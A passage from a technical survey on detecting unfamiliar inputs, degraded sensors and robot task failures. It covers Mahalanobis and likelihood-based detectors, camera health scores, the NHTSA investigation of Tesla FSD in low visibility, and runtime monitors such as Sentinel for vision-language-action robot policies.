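Consider a network with only two features. In the class "cat" both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For an input with features $(u, v)$, the formula becomes

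$$d^2 = \frac{u^2 - 1.6\,uv + v^2}{0.36}$$

An input at $(2, 2)$ has $d^2 = 1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$. An input at $(2, -2)$ has $d^2 = 14.4/0.36 = 40$. Both are the same straight-line distance from the centre, and neither has an extreme value on either feature, but the second has a combination of values that cats almost never have. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 11% of cats are at least as far out as the first input, and only about two in a billion are as far out as the second. With a second class centred on $(6, 6)$ and the same covariance, the squared distances to that class would be 17.8 and 80, so "cat" would still be the nearest class for both.

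This calculation treats every class as an oval cloud of the same shape. A *nearest-neighbour* detector avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert e(x) - e(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

It has to store the training features and search through them. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, with 2,048 features each, this takes about 10 gigabytes, although a sample of the training set may be enough. (Some robot monitors use the same kinds of distance.)

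Neither distance can work if the network gives new objects the same features as familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the familiar images from the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

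### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model estimates $p(x)$, the probability density of the input itself, without using labels. Flagging inputs with a low $p(x)$ sounds like the most principled method of all, and many researchers expected it to be safe from the overconfidence of classifiers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that it can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that computes $p(x)$ exactly, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers. They reported the result in bits per dimension:

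$$\text{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values, and lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical house number got a density about $2^{3300}$ times higher than a typical image of the kind the model had trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing similarly gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

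Density is highest near the centre of a distribution, where there may be hardly any data. If you draw 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the sum of their squares will be close to 3,072. A list of 3,072 zeros has a higher density than any of these draws, but its squares sum to 0. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images and vary less, so they lie closer to the centre, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 can give them a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of an image by making it greyer, and images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood.

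Li and colleagues argue that a better generative model would not solve the problem, because $p(x)$ describes only the familiar inputs, and detection also depends on how likely an input is among unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, so a detector that uses only that density flags both or neither. But −2 is about 400 times more likely among familiar inputs than among unfamiliar ones, while 2 is about 7 times more likely among unfamiliar ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, some generative models that fitted the training data less well were better at detection.

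The detectors also differ in what someone needs in order to run them:

| Detector | What it needs | Extra cost per input | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | Almost none | Confident answers on new classes |
| Energy score | Logits | Almost none | Large logits on new classes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, labelled training data | One distance per class | New classes with the features of old ones |
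| Nearest neighbours | Features, stored training features | A search through the store | New classes with the features of old ones |
| Generative likelihood | A second model, no labels | Running that model | Simple images with little variation |

### Uncertainty as conditions get worse

When conditions change, a classifier's confidence should fall as its accuracy does, even if every input still has a correct label. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, examined whether this happens. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each.

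The methods they compared include *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, and an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the median distortion and for the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
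|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

All methods got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling did well on mild distortions but fell behind the ensemble on stronger ones. On online ad-click data with some input values replaced at random, it even gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Good calibration on ordinary held-out data is therefore weak evidence about calibration in new conditions.

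An ensemble of ten takes ten times the computation and storage of one network, although five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion. Ensembles also have trouble with new classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on the DNA of 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 new ones. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

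### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm, however good, can detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting. They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar data can, with enough of it, get as close as one likes to the lowest error rate possible for its type of model. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

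Detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't learnable if any combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is allowed. One obstacle is that some inputs may occur in both. Whether the system should accept those inputs depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are once the system is in use, and the training data contain no information about that.

Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee that a system can learn to tell them apart. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap may be a familiar kind that the sample happened to miss or an unfamiliar one. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this gives little practical reassurance.

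They also show that detection can be learned in some cases, such as when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that engineers will probably need different detectors for different settings. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits for AUROC, so the problem remains even when a detector only has to rank inputs well.

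Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the amount of training data needed depend on the distribution, whereas the usual definition requires one amount that is enough for every distribution. Detection is still impossible in general, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but it becomes possible if they are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart. Their method then amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ that accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest.

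This may explain why detectors do well on many benchmarks despite the impossibility results. An engineer who relies on the guarantee has to assume a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the space where the detector measures distance. In the experiment with dogs, the network's features had no such gap.

### Whether unfamiliarity predicts failure

Li and colleagues think it is a mistake to use a classifier to detect out-of-distribution inputs at all. Feature distances measure whether an input produces unusual features, and softmax scores measure uncertainty about which of the known labels fits. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues show that this difference matters in practice.

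Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier's uncertainty about which label to give is justified. A softmax detector treats that uncertainty as a sign that the image is unfamiliar, and it separated these familiar images from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Detectors also commonly accept unfamiliar images as familiar. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors that use the logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

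To test distance-based detection, researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier could not separate the hardest sets, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that were useful for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

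One of the usual remedies, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on familiar objects under new conditions by more than 10 percentage points. Hein and colleagues saw no such loss from their noise training, but they measured accuracy only on ordinary test images.

Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of this class. The network then assigned bottles and cans to it, but not hamsters and mice. Ensembles and related methods instead estimate uncertainty about the network's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks with more familiar data, even though new kinds of object remain just as unfamiliar.

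The best reply is the view of Jaeger and colleagues that a detector should predict the classifier's errors, whatever distribution the input came from. They tested how well detectors do this, using photographs from wildlife cameras, microscope images of tissue and several standard collections. They measured the error rate on answered cases, averaged over all possible thresholds, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the results were:

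| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Known categories, subtypes missing from training | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Comparisons between rows mean little because the test images differ. The Mahalanobis distance performed better on new objects from the two photograph collections but worse everywhere else. Across the whole study, no published method beat simple softmax scores over the range of realistic failures. OOD detectors were useful mainly for classes very different from the known ones, though the house numbers in the table are an exception.

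One of Li's examples is a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which had 96% accuracy on its own dataset, Multi-NLI. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, softmax detectors also accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI, another dataset for the same task. This is a failure of OOD detection, but accepting the SNLI examples is the right decision if the model judges them correctly, which the detection figure doesn't measure.

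The reply works well for familiar objects under new conditions. It is much weaker for new classes, where every answer is wrong and both methods in the table still miss many errors. Someone building a classifier should probably start with the maximum softmax probability, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, and add a distance detector only if new classes are likely and the detector catches more errors in tests. If the builder can collect representative examples of the other inputs the classifier may meet, an "anything else" class is also worth trying.

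### Benchmarks and larger models

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Its "full-spectrum" test measures both detection and how well the classifier handles new conditions, which makes it harder for a detector to score well by rejecting everything unusual.

No method is best on every benchmark. In 2025 Li and colleagues still described the maximum softmax probability as highly competitive, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks. Methods that combine logits with features did best on some test sets, but not consistently. Larger networks trained on more data do better. But even with the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet images, any detector using the network's features would have an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of new classes. The best existing detector had a considerably higher error.

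Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, because developers rarely publish the training data. *OODBench* (2026) tests these models on images it classes as out-of-distribution. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 86.7% on familiar images, 74.9% on one set of unfamiliar images and 58.9% on a harder set, where guessing would give 50%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap. A Gemini model prompted this way scored 92.7% on familiar images and about 69% on both unfamiliar sets. Newer models may well score higher. These scores measure accuracy, not whether a model can detect unfamiliar images, so a model with low accuracy could still be safe to use if it abstained on the images it was about to get wrong.

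## Detecting that a sensor has degraded

An input can also be unusual because the sensor has stopped working well. For example, low sun can shine into a camera, dust can scatter a laser scanner's pulses, or mud can cover part of a lens. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs can help identify these problems. Engineers can also use what they know about the sensor's physics, and compare its measurements with earlier ones or with those of other sensors.

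### Why partial degradation is hard to notice

A simple timer can detect a dead camera because the images stop arriving. In fog, the camera still delivers images of the right size on time, and the car-detection network still produces an answer for each one, so a timer can't detect the problem.

The usual model of fog treats each pixel as a mixture of light from the object and light that the fog has scattered:

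$$I'(x) = I(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $I(x)$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ rises with the density of the fog. $t(x)$ is the fraction of the contrast that survives. With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, 55% survives at 20 metres, so a car at that distance is still easy to detect. Only 5% survives at 100 metres, where a car is almost invisible. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver covers those 100 metres in just over three seconds.

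A detector's confidence may not reveal that a sensor has degraded, because the detector gives a confidence only for the objects it finds. Suppose that in clear air it finds two nearby cars with confidences of 0.90 and 0.85, and two distant cars with confidences of 0.50 and 0.40. Fog then hides the distant cars and lowers the other two confidences to 0.85 and 0.80. The average confidence rises from about 0.66 to 0.83, although the detector now misses half the cars.

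Laser scanners, or *lidars*, have a similar problem. They measure distance by timing reflected pulses, and a missing reflection can mean open space, a dark surface that absorbed the pulse, or dust that scattered it. Dust close to the scanner can also reflect pulses and look like an obstacle. If the planning software treats missing reflections as free space, a scanner that has lost half its range will make the road look clear.

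*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) adds that a detector can stay overconfident on degraded images because its training did not include them. By the time missed objects or lost tracks reveal the problem, the vehicle may have no time left to react.

### Checks on a single image

The check that requires the least computation is to measure statistics of the image. Glare raises the share of pixels at maximum brightness, and blur or fog shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels. Standard quality measures such as BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE turn such statistics into one score, without a clean copy of the image for comparison.

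These scores measure how good an image looks, which is only loosely related to whether a detector can use it. An evenly dark image may score poorly but still be good enough for finding cars. A patch of glare over a pedestrian may barely change the score, because a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.05% of a 1920 × 1080 image.

An engineer can also use the fog model in reverse. If the system knows the distances to several similar objects, such as lane markings, it can estimate $\beta$ from how quickly their contrast falls with distance. It can then calculate how many metres the camera can see and compare that with the stopping distance. However, the formula assumes an even haze, so it does not describe a dirty lens or low sun, and a busy road may have few suitable objects.

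### A learned health score

Aher trained a network to estimate a camera's condition from a single image. Real driving data rarely come with labels for how badly an image has degraded, so Aher took images from KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car, and added the damage by computer. There were twelve kinds, including fog, glare, motion blur and a partly blocked lens, each with a known severity from 0 to 1. The network learned to predict the severity $\hat s_i$ of each kind, and a formula combines these into a health score:

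$$\hat H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1-\hat s_i)^{w_i}$$

A score of 1 means a healthy camera, and Aher calls anything below 0.6 critical. The weight $w_i$ is 1.84 for a blocked lens, 1.65 for glare and 0.76 for image compression. Multiplying the terms prevents an average from hiding one severe fault. If the lens is 90% blocked and nothing else is wrong, the average severity over the twelve kinds of fault is only 0.075. A health score based on that average would be 0.925, whereas the product is 0.01.

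To test the score, Aher increased each kind of damage in steps of 0.1 and ran YOLOv8n, a small and widely used object detector, on the same images. The detector counted as failing when its accuracy had dropped by 20%, and the monitor counted as warning when the health score fell below 0.8. The lead time is the difference in severity between the two points. Aher compared the health score with other signals:

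| Signal | Correlation with detector accuracy | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.59 | None |
| NIQE | 0.73 | None |
| PIQE | 0.72 | None |
| The detector's average confidence | 0.90 | None |
| Feature distance from clean images | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Health score | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The detector's confidence tracked its accuracy well but fell too late to give any warning. The distance to clean images, an ordinary out-of-distribution measure, gave some warning.

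The lead of 0.47 is in units of severity, so it doesn't measure time. A car that drives into a fog bank passes through all the severities almost at once. The figure is an average over the seven kinds of damage that made the detector fail, with leads ranging from 0.1 for motion blur to 0.9 for compression. Glare has no lead because even the strongest simulated glare did not cut the detector's accuracy by 20%.

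The leads may be long partly because the monitor warns too readily. It issued a warning for all twelve kinds of damage, including the five that never made the detector fail. For compression, a lead of 0.9 means the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the correct health score is at least 0.92. A monitor that warned on every image would have the longest possible lead, so leads should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

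The correlation of 0.95 also covers only the damage that made the detector fail. For individual kinds of damage, the correlation was 0.99 for rain, 0.25 for a blocked lens and −0.91 for an out-of-focus lens, where the detector's accuracy did not fall steadily as the blur increased.

All these results come from synthetic damage. Aher also ran the monitor, without further training, on DAWN, a set of real photographs taken in bad weather. The monitor recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 84.2%. Some of what it learned therefore transfers to real weather, but recognising snow is much easier than warning before a detector fails in it. Aher acknowledges that real conditions combine faults in ways the simulation cannot reproduce, such as a dirty windscreen with road spray and reflections. A proper validation would need to record visibility, dirt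 on the lens, lighting and detector performance together.

The monitor also maps the unreliable parts of the image. Averaging this map inside the box around a detected pedestrian shows whether that detection is trustworthy. This cannot help when the glare hides a pedestrian completely, because there is no box to average over.

### Comparing measurements over time and between sensors

Some faults show up only when a system compares measurements. A frozen camera may keep sending its last image, which looks normal. The system can check that the time stamps advance and that successive images differ at least slightly, because sensor noise makes them differ in a working camera. Late data are a milder form of the same fault. If a vehicle is approaching a parked car at 30 metres per second, a distance measurement that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by 6 metres.

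Physical limits on movement allow further checks. A car cannot be 60 metres ahead in one image and 90 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. It also should not vanish from the middle of the view unless something has moved in front of it. If a system loses track of a car this way, its sensor may have degraded, even if the system detects nothing wrong in the latest image.

Two sensors can check each other. Suppose a camera and a radar estimate the distance to the same car as $x_1$ and $x_2$, with independent errors of variance $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The system computes

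$$d^2 = \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance for a single number. If the errors follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ exceeds 9 only about once in 370 comparisons. With typical errors of 4 metres for the camera and 1 metre for the radar, estimates of 40 and 47 metres give $d^2 = 2.9$, which is unremarkable. Estimates of 70 and 50 metres give 23.5, so at least one sensor is almost certainly wrong.

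The calculation does not show which sensor is wrong. A third sensor or knowledge of the conditions can settle this. Radar waves are much longer than light waves and pass through most dust and fog, so a robot whose lidar returns become sparse in a dust cloud has good reason to switch to radar. Two sensors that agree may also both be wrong if they share a weakness. For example, glare from a low sun can affect two cameras behind the same windscreen.

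Aher calls checks of this kind reactive because the system can't notice anything until the sensors measurably disagree. That is true of faults that grow slowly, but if a radar detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead and the camera does not, the sensors disagree well before the vehicle is in danger.

### Introspective perception

A health score depends on someone's list of possible faults. *Introspective perception* instead trains a second network to predict, from the raw input, how wrong a particular vision system will be. This second network can learn to ignore damage that does not affect that system, and to flag undamaged images that the system is likely to get wrong.

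Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built such a monitor for a drone that flew between trees using one forward-facing camera. The vision system estimated the distances to obstacles, and a planner chose among 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long. To train the monitor, the researchers mounted a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views, next to the ordinary one:

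1. They recorded flights at several places in summer and winter, and ran the single-camera system and the stereo system on the same scenes.
2. For each image, they computed the fraction of paths that the single-camera system had correctly labelled as clear or blocked, treating the stereo result as the truth.
3. They trained a network to predict this performance from the image and from the apparent motion between images. Motion matters because fast rotation spoils the distance estimates.

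The labels required no human work. The researchers collected 60,000 images and set aside 10,000 for validation. They took the validation images from continuous stretches of video because neighbouring images are nearly identical, so a random split would have made the test too easy.

They then discarded the images with the worst predicted reliability and measured the error on the rest, much as in a risk-coverage curve. The monitor did better than the vision system's own uncertainty estimate. It also worked with two other methods of estimating distance. The least accurate method's own confidence was close to useless, but the monitor still separated good images from bad ones. The monitor is also fast because it does not have to wait for the vision system's output.

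In flight, a predicted failure score above 0.5 made the drone move without rotating for three seconds, so that it could take images under different conditions. With this system, the drone flew about 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene. It did much better than without the monitor, especially among dense trees. The monitor flagged overexposed images, sharp turns and open ground, which was new to it. The researchers had no stereo reference during these flights, so they could not count the false alarms. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the warnings and how much from the manoeuvres, which might have helped somewhat even at random moments.

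Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, object that earlier monitors needed enough labelled failures before deployment, and predicted only whether the system would fail. Their version predicts the distribution of the error. If $x$ is the true state of the world and $z$ is the sensor data, the estimate is

$$\hat x = x \oplus \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \phi(z)$$

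where the monitor learns $\phi$, and $\oplus$ is a form of addition that also works for positions and rotations. A planner can then treat a distance of 10 metres with a likely error of 5 metres very differently from one with a likely error of 20 centimetres.

The robot also keeps learning in the environment where it operates, gathering its own labels by checking its perception against other sensors and against later views of the same place. Rabiee and Biswas applied this to stereo distance estimation and to a system that builds a map while locating the robot on it. They report that the method predicted errors accurately and significantly improved estimates of the robot's state.

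This method is limited by its reference, which can fail in the same conditions as the sensor being monitored. Fog blinds a stereo pair as well as a single camera, so a monitor trained on stereo labels learns little about fog. Radar would be a better reference there. Later detections might also provide labels. If a car misses a lorry at 80 metres in glare but detects it at 20 metres, it can label the earlier image as a failure. The extra sensor is needed only for training. Daftry's drone estimated distances in flight with a single camera, using a monitor that had learned from stereo.

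### The investigation of Tesla's warning system

The most detailed public case of a failure to recognise degraded sensors involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person supervises. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian. CBS News gives the place and date of that crash as Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

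Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that was meant to detect when the cameras were no longer good enough. NHTSA is investigating whether this software fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

In March 2026 NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

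Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update could have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

NHTSA then moved the investigation to an *engineering analysis*, which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the document opening the analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated software and listed six more recent incidents to examine.

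These documents are strong evidence that the warning software can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. NHTSA started from crashes, so its sample leaves out the occasions when FSD warned in time and no crash followed. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for crashes, and NHTSA believes these gaps could have led to under-reporting.

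### The time between losing sight and warning the driver

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For conditions in which FSD hands control back to the driver, it asked for four intervals:

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
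- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and whether the car brakes or slows before it disengages.

An invented example shows why the intervals matter. A car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 120 metres ahead when the sun blinds its cameras. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 64 metres to stop. That leaves 56 metres, or 1.9 seconds, for the system to recognise the glare, alert the driver and get a response. If recognition and the alert take one second, the driver has 0.9 seconds to understand the situation and start braking. A detector that took two seconds would alert the driver too late to stop, even if it always recognised glare correctly.

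The driver also has to notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded operation from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any tests of how the change affected safety. Tesla may have wanted to annoy drivers less with false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks gives the driver 3.6 false alarms per hour.

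NHTSA requested the figures needed to judge this trade-off. For two versions of the detection software, it asked for the numbers of correct warnings, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the software correctly gave no warning, along with the thresholds and the number of training examples that contained fog, glare or dust. It also asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether it led to more missed cases.

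Time's *U.S. to Probe Tesla Full Self-Driving System After Pedestrian Killed* reports Tesla's general position that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene. NHTSA replied in effect that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had stopped working properly, or that they had to act. It also asked Tesla to assess the accuracy of 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

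The answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of them, but not for the time intervals. The case still seems to be open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese portal Sina, treated it as ongoing on 5 December.

### Whether cameras alone are enough

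According to 试驾备忘录, Musk has defended Tesla's decision to use only cameras by arguing that conflicting data from several sensors confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla built a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

In theory, a second sensor always helps if the system weights each measurement by its precision and has the correct error variance for each sensor. A camera with an error variance of 16 and a radar with a variance of 1 give a combined estimate with a variance of 0.94, lower than either alone. If the radar instead reports a bridge over the road as an obstacle, with high confidence, the combined estimate is worse than the camera's, and the car may brake hard for no reason.

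However, this argument is about which sensor should control the car. The system can notice that something is wrong without deciding which sensor is right, and it can slow down or alert the driver if the disagreement lasts. This causes more false alarms, and how many depends on the quality of the radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report, says that Musk conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, while maintaining that no satisfactory radar existed.

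Tesla is also trying to improve the camera data. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network receives the raw brightness counts from the camera chip instead of a processed picture. This could well help with glare, because processing can turn a very bright area into uniform white even where the chip recorded some detail. It cannot recover detail where the chip itself was overloaded, and it helps much less in thick fog or dust, because little light from the hidden object reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the feature in reduced visibility and for an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

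A car with only cameras can check them by comparing successive images, computing a health score, and using a monitor that engineers trained with radar as the reference. With these checks it could recognise that it cannot see far enough and slow down. Critics of the camera-only design therefore go too far when they argue that a single type of sensor has nothing to be checked against. But the car still lacks a measurement that does not depend on light, which radar could often provide, so it has no way to find out whether there is a stationary lorry in the fog.

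During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has requested the tests and messages behind it.

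## Monitoring a robot's behaviour for signs of failure

A robot can fail even when all its sensors work. It may drop a cup, hover in front of a drawer without opening it, or put the right object in the wrong box. During an attempt at a task, a *runtime monitor* uses the observations and actions so far to predict whether the attempt will fail if the robot carries on.

Most of the recent monitors are for *vision-language-action* (VLA) policies, which are neural networks trained on images and text and then on demonstrations of robot tasks. A VLA policy takes in camera images, the robot's own position and a written instruction, and computes a short sequence of future movements called an *action chunk*.

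### Early warnings and false alarms

A monitor computes a failure score $s_t$ at each time $t$ and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The *detection time* is the time of the first alarm:

$$T_\delta = \min\{t : s_t > \delta\}$$

It is infinite if there is no alarm. Lowering $\delta$ gives earlier alarms and catches more failures, but also interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded.

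One false alarm is enough to interrupt an attempt, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured over the whole attempt. If a monitor makes 100 independent checks during each attempt, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt about 63% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

An average detection time can make a poor monitor look good if it leaves out the failures the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor catches two failures out of four, one 20% of the way through its run and the other 40%. The average for those two is 30%. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) counts each missed failure as 100%, which raises the average to 65%. Like the lead times of Aher's camera monitor, this figure still means little without a false-alarm rate.

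### Comparing successive plans

Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024, checks whether a robot keeps changing its plans (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). For example, a robot might plan 16 movements, carry out 8 and then make a new plan. The last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, so they should roughly agree. If the robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, it may well hit the obstacle.

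Two single plans can differ for harmless reasons, because the policy is partly random and both ways round the obstacle may be fine. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance $D_i$ between the old set and the new set over the moments they share. It adds up these distances during the attempt:

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D_i$$

The sum can reveal both large changes of plan and slight disagreement that lasts throughout the attempt. In a simulation where two mobile robots closed a box, this check caught 99% of failures and flagged 6% of successful attempts.

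### Setting the threshold from successful attempts

Sentinel's plan check needs no examples of failure, because its threshold is set using only the final sum of distances from each successful attempt. The final sum is enough because the distances are never negative, so the running sum never falls and any attempt that crosses the threshold also ends above it.

Conformal calibration then limits false alarms, provided that new successful attempts resemble the old ones. With 50 successful attempts and the threshold at the 49th smallest sum, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or about 4%. With only ten attempts, even a threshold at the highest sum only lowers the bound to 1/11, or about 9%. These bounds apply to the whole attempt, however many checks it includes.

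They don't show how many failures the monitor will miss. Suppose successful attempts end with sums between 10 and 20. A robot whose plans keep changing might reach 40 and trigger the alarm, but a robot that has stopped in front of a drawer and keeps computing the same plan might end at 3. A threshold low enough to catch the stopped robot would also flag every success. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the plan check caught only 44% of them.

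Sentinel therefore also gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is making progress. This needs no examples of failed attempts either. Agia mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When it saw only one image in the box-closing task, it flagged every attempt, including the successful ones. With video, it accepted 91% of successes and caught 77% of failures. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be fast enough when a robot has stalled but not when it is about to hit something.

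In the tests with mostly calm failures, the two checks together caught 93% of failures but raised 7 more false alarms per 100 successful attempts. Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair, in ten successful attempts and ten failed ones. The plan check caught eight failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the combination caught all ten with one false alarm. This is encouraging, but with only ten failures to catch, a monitor that catches 75% of failures would still catch all of them about 6% of the time.

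### Combining plans with internal features

Sampling many plans at every step is slow for large VLA policies, so VLA-FAIL compares only the plans the policy has already computed. It measures how far apart two successive plans put the robot's hand at the same moments, and divides this by how far the hand moves in that time, because a mismatch of one centimetre matters more during a small, precise movement. It then smooths the result, giving each new value a weight of 10%. A single sensible change of plan therefore has little effect, but when a disagreement lasts, the score takes about seven new plans to move halfway to its new level.

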